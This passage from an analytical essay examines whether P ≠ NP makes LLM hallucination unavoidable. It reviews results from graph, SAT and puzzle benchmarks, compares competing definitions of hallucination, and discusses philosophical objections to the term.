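Xu and colleagues present these failures as consistent with their theory, but the details suggest another cause. GPT-4 Turbo failed to list every seven-letter string made from two letters, a total of 896 letters, but it listed every five-letter string made from a, b and c, a total of 1,215. It then failed at the second task when the letters were x, y and z, although changing the letters makes no difference to the computation required.

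They also conclude that the number of parameters and the size of the context window made little difference, although GPT-4 managed much longer lists than Llama 2. The models were instructed not to give false information if they didn't know the answer, but the scoring recorded only success or failure, so it didn't distinguish an abstention from a wrong list.

### Graph problems, small and large

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GraphArena*, classified wrong answers in more detail. They gave ten models 10,000 problems about graphs (networks of nodes joined by links) taken from real data such as academic collaborations, flight routes and molecules. Four of the tasks, including finding the shortest path between two nodes, have polynomial-time algorithms. The other six are NP-hard, including the travelling salesman problem and finding the largest clique (a group of nodes all linked to one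 another).

Each task had 500 small graphs and 500 large ones. The small graphs had between 4 and 19 nodes and the large ones between 10 and 50, with narrower ranges for each task. A program then put each response into one of four categories:

- *Correct* answers were the best possible.
- *Suboptimal* answers obeyed the rules of the task, but a better one existed.
- *Hallucinatory* answers had the right format but broke the rules, for example by naming a "clique" in which two nodes were not linked.
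- *Missing* answers could not be read, or the model gave none.

The table shows the results for two of the strongest models. The suboptimal and missing shares follow by subtraction from the published figures.

| Model and tasks | Correct | Suboptimal | Hallucinatory | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, polynomial-time, small | 82.2% | 4.3% | 13.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, polynomial-time, large | 58.7% | 11.8% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
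| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, NP-hard, small | 47.8% | 26.6% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, NP-hard, large | 7.2% | 44.7% | 47.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, polynomial-time, small | 76.9% | 7.7% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o, polynomial-time, large | 43.5% | 15.4% | 37.3% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o, NP-hard, small | 47.3% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o, NP-hard, large | 6.3% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 3.0% |

Accuracy on large graphs is far lower for the NP-hard tasks, as one would expect if complexity mattered. However, most of the difference comes from suboptimal answers. Finding the *best* answer is the hard part of these tasks. Finding one that obeys the rules is often trivial, since even a single node counts as a clique, for instance. Complexity theory therefore doesn't explain why nearly half of the answers broke the rules.

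On small graphs, five of the ten models gave hallucinatory answers more often on the polynomial-time tasks than on the NP-hard ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gave them 53.9% of the time on polynomial-time tasks and 41.7% of the time on NP-hard tasks. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 61.4% and 42.6%.

Problem size had a large effect even on a task that an efficient algorithm can solve. The diameter of a graph is the greatest distance between any two of its nodes, counting links along the shortest path. An ordinary program can find it almost instantly for a graph of 30 nodes, but GPT-4o's rate of hallucinatory answers rose from 16% on graphs with 5 nodes to more than 80% on graphs with 30.

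Tang and colleagues did not measure abstention separately, so a refusal would count as a missing answer. They report that under 1% of answers were missing in most cases. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which gave no readable answer to more than a third of the large NP-hard problems.

### Comparing tasks of the same size

Complexity class predicts accuracy poorly, which is hard to see in averages over several tasks. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) includes GraphArena results for later models, task by task. Five of the tasks use large graphs with 15 to 30 nodes. The last column is for Llama-GT, a version of Llama adapted to graph problems.

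| Task | Class | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | Polynomial-time | 24.6% | 93.2% | 83.6% |
| Diameter | Polynomial-time | 1.6% | 44.8% | 60.0% |
| Largest clique | NP-hard | 6.4% | 29.0% | 63.4% |
| Largest independent set | NP-hard | 1.4% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Smallest vertex cover | NP-hard | 7.4% | 12.0% | 74.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 did better on both polynomial-time tasks than on any of the three NP-hard ones. But Llama-GT did better on all three NP-hard tasks than on the polynomial-time diameter task, and GPT-4o-mini did better on two of them.

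The last two rows cover closely related problems. An independent set is a group of nodes with no links between them, and a vertex cover is a group that includes at least one end of every link. The nodes left out of a largest independent set always form a smallest vertex cover, so anyone who can solve one problem can solve the other by listing the remaining nodes. Yet DeepSeek-V3 was right two and a half times as often on independent sets. The two tasks may not have used identical graphs, but a gap this large suggests that accuracy depends on the task's familiarity or wording as well as on the underlying problem.

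On large travelling salesman problems, DeepSeek-V3 was right 2.0% of the time and Llama-GT 3.6%. The largest had 20 cities, as in Sikka and Sikka's example. A standard method can solve a problem of that size in about $20^2 \times 2^{20}$, or 400 million, steps by storing the best partial routes instead of comparing routes one at a time. That is a lot to write out in a chain of thought, but an ordinary computer can do it in a few seconds at most.

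### Random 3-SAT

Researchers can control the difficulty of random 3-SAT formulas by changing the ratio of clauses to variables. The formulas nearly always have a satisfying assignment when the ratio is low and almost never have one when it is high. The change happens at a ratio of about 4.27, which is also where SAT solvers have to search the most.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on formulas with up to 10 variables. It presented some formulas in logical notation and others as a puzzle about choosing dishes to suit everyone's likes and dislikes. In the main version, the model had to find a solution or report that there was none, with no option to abstain.

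GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well when there were few or many clauses, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region between. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of thought, did better in the hard region than the other four did in the easy regions. It was also almost always right on 2-SAT, whose clauses have two terms each, and Horn-SAT, whose clauses each have at most one term without a "not". Both can be solved in polynomial time.

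These results fit the complexity account better than the graph results do, because accuracy fell where solvers must search more. But a formula with 10 variables has only 1,024 possible assignments and, in the hard region, about 43 clauses, so checking every assignment against every clause takes at most about 44,000 steps. The models other than R1 also did worse on 2-SAT near its threshold of one clause per variable, even though 2-SAT has a fast algorithm.

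R1's chain of thought shows how some of the errors arose. R1 tried values for the variables, followed their consequences and backtracked when it reached a contradiction, much as a SAT solver does. In one case it stopped before exploring every branch and declared a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. It also sometimes overlooked a clause, or kept a variable's value after undoing the choice that had determined it. These last two are bookkeeping errors that could also occur on an easy problem.

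*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas. The first test used random formulas with 75 variables, 320 formulas at each of five ratios between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable. Most of the models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so they were almost always right at 3.5 clauses per variable and almost always wrong at 5 or more, where nearly every formula is unsatisfiable. Formulas with 5.5 clauses per variable are easier for a solver than those near 4.27, so this pattern reflects a habit of answering yes, not the difficulty of the search.

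To keep models from scoring well by favoring one answer, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of almost identical formulas. They started with an unsatisfiable formula and changed one term or deleted one clause to make it satisfiable. A model earned credit for a pair only if it judged both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" would score zero, and tossing a coin for each formula would score about 25%.

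The test used 70 pairs of formulas at each size. Scores were close to 100% for the smallest formulas but fell as the number of variables grew. At 25 variables, GPT-5 scored 79%, while models without special training in reasoning typically scored below 20%. Those models did worse than random guessing because they often answered yes to both formulas in a pair. At 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit.

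The instructions listed "SATISFIABLE" and "UNSATISFIABLE" as answers but not "I don't know", so the experiment did not measure abstention. GPT-5's timeouts belong in a separate category because a model that runs out of time has failed to solve the formula but has produced no false answer.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the paired test on 2-SAT, using the same kind of instructions. GPT-5 still scored highly at 50 variables. This contrast with 3-SAT is probably the best evidence for the complexity account in any of these tests, because the model and the number of variables were the same. However, the formulas differed in length. The unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables had between 175 and 200 clauses, whereas 2-SAT formulas with 50 variables usually become unsatisfiable at around 50 clauses. Claude Opus 4 also failed on almost all pairs of 2-SAT formulas with more than 10 variables,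 even though a fast algorithm for 2-SAT exists.

Zhang and colleagues also translated their 3-SAT formulas into vertex cover problems with the same yes-or-no answers, and GPT-5's score at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. Both problems are NP-complete, but the translated version is much longer. The standard translation turns a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses into a graph with 350 nodes.

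Zhang and colleagues used MiniSat, an ordinary SAT solver first described in 2003, to find the right answer to every one of these formulas, including those with 140 variables.

### The dispute over long puzzles

*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) responds to another series of tests, in which Shojaee and colleagues gave models four kinds of puzzle that need many moves. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. As the puzzles got bigger, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Models that wrote a chain of thought could solve bigger puzzles before this happened, but they eventually wrote less as the puzzles got harder. Even giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely changed the size at which they failed.

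Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on the models' ability to reason. Khan and colleagues blame the conditions of the test. With $N$ disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes $2^N - 1$ moves, and they estimate that each move uses about eight tokens. Thirteen disks therefore require

$$8 \times (2^{13} - 1) = 65{,}528$$

tokens, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. Small errors also accumulate. A model that makes each move correctly with a probability of 99.99% has only about a 44% chance of completing all 8,191 moves.

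Both points are right, but they leave some results unexplained. Ten disks need only about 8,200 tokens for the moves, and the same accuracy per move would give a 90% chance of success. The token limit also can't directly explain why models began to write less while still well below it. The Tower of Hanoi, like the task of listing strings, has a long answer but easy steps, so failure on it is no evidence about NP-hardness.

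Khan and colleagues then tried a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river, with restrictions on who may be left together. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed on puzzles with as few as five pairs and a boat for three, and it sometimes answered that solvable puzzles were "logically impossible". This false definite answer is particularly misleading because it presents a failure to find a solution as proof that none exists.

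When it could write and run Python programs, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first method failed in a simulation it ran, so it switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, also with Python, solved versions with up to five pairs but gave an invalid solution for 20. These are individual demonstrations, not measured success rates, and Khan and colleagues did not report how often either model abstained. Still, they show that o4-mini's failure without tools was not a fixed limit of the model.

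### How much tools help

Tang and colleagues measured the effect of tools more systematically by asking models to write and run code for the GraphArena problems. The gains were mixed:

| GPT-4o on GraphArena | Correct without code | Correct with code | Hallucinatory without code | Hallucinatory with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time, small | 76.9% | 62.7% | 13.4% | 18.9% |
| Polynomial-time, large | 43.5% | 51.1% | 37.3% | 23.0% |
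| NP-hard, small | 47.3% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 16.8% |
| NP-hard, large | 6.3% | 7.9% | 43.6% | 35.4% |

On large NP-hard problems, fewer answers broke the rules, but the combined share of correct and suboptimal answers also fell, from 53.4% to 46.8%. Much of the apparent improvement came from missing answers, which rose from 3% to about 18%. The pattern was stronger for the code-writing version of DeepSeek-V2, whose hallucinatory answers on these problems fell from 58.1% to 37.5% while missing answers rose from about 1% to 39%.

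Tang and colleagues suggest that, on small graphs, the models made mistakes copying the graph from the text and writing the code. Computational difficulty can't be the main obstacle, because the researchers' own exact programs found the best answer to every problem. Code helps only if the model writes the right program and gives it the right data, and later models may be much better at both.

Tang and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini answer several times and used a checker to pick the best response. Hallucinatory answers became much rarer, but accuracy improved noticeably only on simpler tasks such as connected components. Complexity theory helps to explain this result, because a checker can easily reject a group that is not a clique, but it is much harder to recognise that a valid clique is the largest one.

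### What would support the complexity account

A fair test would compare problems that differ in difficulty but not in length, wording or the size of the answer. For example, researchers could give a model many 3-SAT formulas with 200 variables and 850 clauses, and record how much searching a good solver needs for each. If hardness causes the errors, the model should be wrong more often on the formulas that need more searching, and renaming the variables in a formula should not change the error rate.

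Giving models more computation would also help show whether complexity causes their errors. If it does, a moderately longer chain of thought should remove most errors on polynomial-time problems as the problems grow. The length needed for hard formulas should grow much faster, and errors should return whenever developers cap the length. A solver should also remove the errors, until the formulas become too hard for it.

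Such a pattern would show that the amount of computation that searching requires causes errors at the tested sizes, but not that P ≠ NP. It could also appear if SAT had a polynomial-time algorithm that nobody had found or that was too slow to use.

The test would also have to offer "I don't know" as an answer and take away points for wrong answers. To find out why a model gives a false answer instead of abstaining, researchers would need to vary the reward for guessing while keeping the formulas the same.

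## Whether a wrong answer to a hard problem is a hallucination

In tests on graph problems, Tang and colleagues called an answer hallucinatory if it broke the rules of the problem, and suboptimal if it obeyed the rules but wasn't the best solution. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, both would be hallucinations, because neither matches the correct output. Whether P ≠ NP makes hallucination unavoidable therefore depends partly on which definition is used.

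### How the definitions differ

In their introduction, Xu and colleagues describe hallucination as plausible but factually incorrect or nonsensical information. Their theorems use a different definition. Let $h^{[i]}$ be a model after $i$ training examples, and let $f(s)$ be the only correct output for the input $s$. The model hallucinates if

$$\forall i\ \exists s:\ h^{[i]}(s) \neq f(s).$$

Under Xu and colleagues' definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input. The definition applies to a whole model rather than to a single answer. A model that invented thousands of facts early in its training but eventually became perfect would not count as hallucinating. A model that stayed wrong about one formula forever would count, as would one that stayed wrong about everything. Xu and colleagues also write of hallucinating on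 a particular input, which most naturally means giving any output that differs from the correct one.

Imamura counts only wrong yes-or-no answers as hallucinations. He calls this sense "deliberately narrow" and does not claim that it covers every use of the word. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as one kind of error: overconfident, plausible falsehoods. Their examples of errors also include the greeting "Greatings. How kan eye help?", which is misspelled but asserts nothing false.

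Surveys usually define hallucination by comparing a model's output with a source text. This suits the tasks that *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) mainly covers, such as summarisation and translation. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that says the FDA rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the article.

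The papers define extrinsic hallucination differently. Both Cossio and Kalai et al. require a conflict with the training data or with reality. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, requires only that the source not support the statement, even if the statement is true. Under this definition, if the summary correctly added that the FDA has its headquarters in Maryland, this would be an extrinsic hallucination because the article does not mention it.

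| Definition | What counts | Must it be false? | Does "I don't know" count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, for one input | Any output except the single correct one | No, it only has to differ | Yes, unless it is the correct output |
| Imamura | A wrong yes or a wrong no | Yes | No |
| Kalai and colleagues | An overconfident, plausible falsehood | Yes | No |
| Surveys, intrinsic | A statement that contradicts the source | No, because the source may be wrong | No |
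| Surveys, extrinsic (as in *Large Language Models Hallucination*) | A statement that the source does not support | No | No |

Kalai and colleagues mention another common definition, under which a hallucination is text that has no basis in the training data or the prompt. They point out that their lower bound on errors covers this definition too, because they assume that the training text contains no errors and so cannot be the basis for a false statement.

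Xu and colleagues chose a formal definition because they consider hallucination extremely difficult to define for the real world. They write that a formal account of meaning in the real world is still an open problem, and cite Kees van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) in support.

### Five cases

The following cases show where the definitions agree and where they don't:

- A lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent, and it cites a court decision that does not exist.
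- DeepSeek-V3 gives 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday.
- A model says that a formula has no satisfying assignment, although it has one.
- A SAT solver reaches its time limit and stops without an answer.
- A model says, "My guess is that this formula has no solution, but I have tried only 1,000 assignments." The formula does have a solution.

In the table, a careful speaker is someone who states as fact only what they have good grounds for.

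| Case | False? | Stated as fact? | Unsupported? | Could a careful speaker avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by looking it up or citing nothing |
| Wrong birthday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by saying "I don't know" |
| False "unsatisfiable" | Yes | Yes | Yes, since no valid proof can exist | Yes, by saying "I found no solution" |
| Timeout | No | No answer given | No | There is no falsehood to avoid |
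| Flagged guess | Yes | No | Largely, but the reply admits it | Yes, but it is an honest reply |

A familiar example of the first case is the lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare a brief in 2023 and discovered that most of the court cases it cited did not exist. Kalai and colleagues got a similar result when they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. The other two gave different titles, dated 2005 and 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, as the dissertation dates from 2001.

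The false answer "unsatisfiable" has the same four features as the invented citation, so a wrong answer to a hard problem can be a hallucination in the everyday sense. The problem's difficulty may explain why the model found no solution, but not why it claimed that none exists.

Inventing an answer is still different from miscalculating one. When DeepSeek-R1 declared a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, it had carried out much of a real search but stopped before exploring every branch. If a mathematician made the same slip, most people would call it a mistake, not a fabrication. However, the definition of hallucination that Kalai and colleagues use does not depend on how a falsehood arose, so it includes confident miscalculations. They count a wrong number of Ds in DEEPSEEK as a hallucination, for example.

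The definitions disagree more about the timeout. Suppose the solver prints "time limit reached". Xu and colleagues would have to count this as a hallucination, as they would "I don't know". Imamura would treat it as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination either, because the message is true.

The flagged guess is the hardest to classify. Xu and colleagues count it as a hallucination because it differs from the correct output. Imamura allows only three outputs, so someone has to decide whether the reply is a "no" or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues are concerned with overconfidence, which this reply doesn't show. But their theorem works with any set of errors, so a developer could choose to include wrong guesses.

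Users may dislike a model flagging its guesses, even if doing so is honest. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues (2024) in which many users preferred falsehoods, whether stated confidently or not marked as uncertain, to an admission that the system did not know.

The definitions would disagree in a different way about a lucky guess. If DeepSeek-V3 had happened to give Kalai's real birthday, the answer would have been true but just as unsupported. It would be an extrinsic hallucination by the definition in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, since the prompt contains no date. It would not be a hallucination by the definitions of Xu and colleagues, Imamura, or Kalai and colleagues.

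### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world because their formal world is part of the real world and real language models are among the models they study. They also argue that their idealised models are more powerful than real ones because they can be trained on any finite number of correct examples for any length of time. Any limit on the idealised models should therefore apply to real ones too.

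On its best reading, this argument counts a wrong answer on any input as an error. A SAT formula has the same correct answer in a chat window as in a theorem. If P ≠ NP, and a polynomial-time model must answer yes or no to formulas of every length, then it will answer wrongly on some formula that a person could in principle type, so the problem is not confined to an artificial world.

The argument changes the meaning of "hallucination" partway through. The theorem shows that a real model will give an output that differs from the correct one, but not that this output will be plausible or stated as fact, as the word "hallucination" usually implies.

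The questions in the theorem also differ from the usual examples of hallucination. SAT requires a search, whereas most everyday cases require only recall. A computer with a sorted index of ten million court decisions needs about 24 comparisons to find out whether a particular one exists, because each comparison halves the number of entries left. A chatbot invents a decision because it has no reliable record to consult or has not consulted one, not because it ran out of time on a hard problem.

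A model sometimes gives a false answer even when it has the information needed to avoid the error. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, describe a prompt stating that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asking how this influenced his philosophy. A model may reply with a fluent account of the influence, although Aristotle lived some 1,900 years before Galileo. The same model often gives the right dates when asked when each man lived, and comparing two dates takes very little computation. Ackermann and Emanuilov add that the newest models are less likely to make this particular mistake.

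Xu and colleagues partly acknowledge this gap by listing as a limitation that their work does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. Such hallucinations include the invented citation, the birthday and Aristotle's lessons from Galileo.

Other writers have dropped the qualification. Cossio defines hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content" and presents the theorems of Xu and colleagues as proof that "current and future LLMs will always exhibit some form of hallucination". The theorems do not prove this under his definition, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question disagrees with the answer key without stating anything false. Cossio concludes that developers should concentrate on detecting errors and keeping people involved in important decisions, which is reasonable advice for any system that makes mistakes, even avoidable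 ones.

### If P equals NP, and if it does not

A fast algorithm for SAT would prove that P equals NP. A model that ran it would never have to guess whether a formula is satisfiable. The algorithm could also improve training. It could find the smallest circuit that reproduces a set of examples, because checking whether a candidate circuit fits them is easy. This might remove errors that arise when a model misses a pattern in its data.

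Models would still invent birthdays, because the bound that Kalai and colleagues proved for those errors applies to any algorithm, however fast. They might also still give some wrong answers about formulas, because even if a fast algorithm existed, a model might not use it or carry it out correctly. Models have miscounted letters, for example, although counting letters is computationally easy.

If someone instead proved P ≠ NP, the certificate-checking model would have to decline infinitely many questions, but it would still never make a false statement about a formula.

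A model that must answer yes or no can give a wrong answer without presenting it as fact. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a test which doesn't penalise errors could tell the model, "Make your best guess even if you are unsure". Anyone who has read this instruction knows that the answers include guesses. Similarly, a pupil who has to tick "true" or "false" for every statement in a quiz isn't claiming to know all the answers.

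The argument from P ≠ NP works only if the model is not allowed to abstain. Someone who knew about that rule would have no reason to treat a bare "no" as an established fact, but an ordinary user does not know about it and sees only the confident reply. The proof therefore implies hallucination in the everyday sense only if the system is also designed to present its forced answers as knowledge, which complexity theory does not require.

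P ≠ NP is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to state falsehoods as fact. It can still contribute, because a model that tends to state guesses as fact has more occasions to do so if there are many questions it cannot answer in time.

### The case for a wide definition

The cause of an error makes little difference to the person it misleads. Suppose a hospital manager asks a model for a nursing rota that satisfies 40 rules, and the model replies that none exists. If this is false, the hospital may pay for agency staff it does not need. The manager cannot tell from the reply whether the model ran out of computation, miscopied a rule or never searched. A student who relies on a confident but invalid proof is in the same position.

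Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, argues for counting as a hallucination any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if the statement itself is true. One of his examples comes from an automatically written basketball report, which says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but he was playing for the other team.

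Under his definition, whether a true statement about a hard problem counts as a hallucination can depend on the reader. Suppose a model truthfully reports that it tried 1,000 assignments for a formula with 100 letters and that none of them worked. There are about $10^{30}$ assignments, so this is hardly any evidence that the formula has no solution. A reader who doesn't know that may conclude that it has none, and the report would then count as a hallucination. A mathematician could read the same report without being misled. Reiter reports similar disagreements among readers, for instance over whether a basketball team's "frontcourt" means two players or three.

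Researchers already use "hallucination" for more than invented facts. According to *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026), recent work has identified hallucinations in computer code and symbolic reasoning, where the output may follow the rules of notation and still be wrong. For example, a program might use a variable that does not exist. Someone who accepts this usage has no obvious reason to exclude a false answer of "unsatisfiable".

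A wide definition also encourages people to measure the total harm from errors. Xu and colleagues mention an airline that was liable for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger, and the passenger's loss would have been the same whatever had gone wrong inside the model. But the total number of errors can be a poor guide to harm. Reiter notes that a medical summary which wrongly says the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. He would prefer a system with more hallucinations if fewer of them were harmful.

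The same is true of hard problems. If a model calls a delivery route the shortest when a route 0.01% shorter exists, the claim is false but does almost no harm. A false claim that no workable rota exists may do a great deal of harm. The formal definition used by Xu and colleagues does not distinguish between these two errors.

The main disadvantage of a wide definition is that it groups errors with different remedies. A database can supply a missing birthday but not the answer to a new formula, which a SAT solver can compute. If "hallucination" covers every error, it is also much less surprising that hallucination is inevitable. A pocket calculator will always give slightly incorrect answers for some inputs, such as 0.33333333 for one third, but few people would say that it hallucinates.

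People can still use the wide definition to decide how far to trust a model, as long as they don't treat a theorem about hard problems as an explanation of invented citations.

### Disputes over the word itself

Some philosophers reject the word "hallucination" for any language model error. In people, a hallucination is an experience of something that is not there, and a model that gives a wrong date has not misperceived anything.

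In 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed the term "bullshit" instead of "hallucination", borrowing it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they explain that a bullshitter does not care whether their statements are true. They argue that, to the extent that ChatGPT intends anything, it intends to produce convincing humanlike text, so it is bullshitting "even when it says true things". They think the word matters partly because it affects how the public understands the technology.

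The term "bullshit" describes how a model produces its answers, not whether they are right. If a model answered "unsatisfiable" without examining the formula, the answer would be bullshit whether or not it was correct. The term therefore cannot replace "hallucination" in a theorem about errors. It also matters less when a program checks each answer before the user sees it, because an assignment that passes the check satisfies the formula even if the model suggested it without regard for the truth.

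*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a Springer Nature forum, objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit applies to agents and that ChatGPT is not one. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) go further in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, arguing that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong model for understanding their mistakes. If they are right, it would be clearer to speak of false answers. The argument from P ≠ NP would be unaffected, since it needs only the idea of a wrong yes-or-no answer.

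A more radical view is that everything a language model writes is a hallucination. Ackermann and Emanuilov come close to this view. They define hallucination as fluent text with no grounding in the world, and they blame the design of the transformer. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they hold that people understand words by living in a world with time, moods and practical concerns. A transformer, they argue, only relates tokens to other tokens. Their examples are mostly false or confused answers, but if no token is ever grounded, their definition seems to include true answers as well.

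This view is partly right, because a model uses the same procedure to produce a true date and a false one. Ackermann and Emanuilov also claim that a transformer cannot abstain because it must always produce another token, but this doesn't follow, since "I don't know" is itself a sequence of tokens, and models often produce it.

Calling all output hallucination also makes the word much less useful. Hallucination would be inevitable by definition, and nobody would need P ≠ NP, diagonalisation or a count of rare birthdays in the training data to prove it. Even "Paris is the capital of France" would be a hallucination when a model wrote it. The hallucination rate would always be 100%, so developers could not reduce it, and a lawyer checking whether a cited case was real would need another word for a made-up one.
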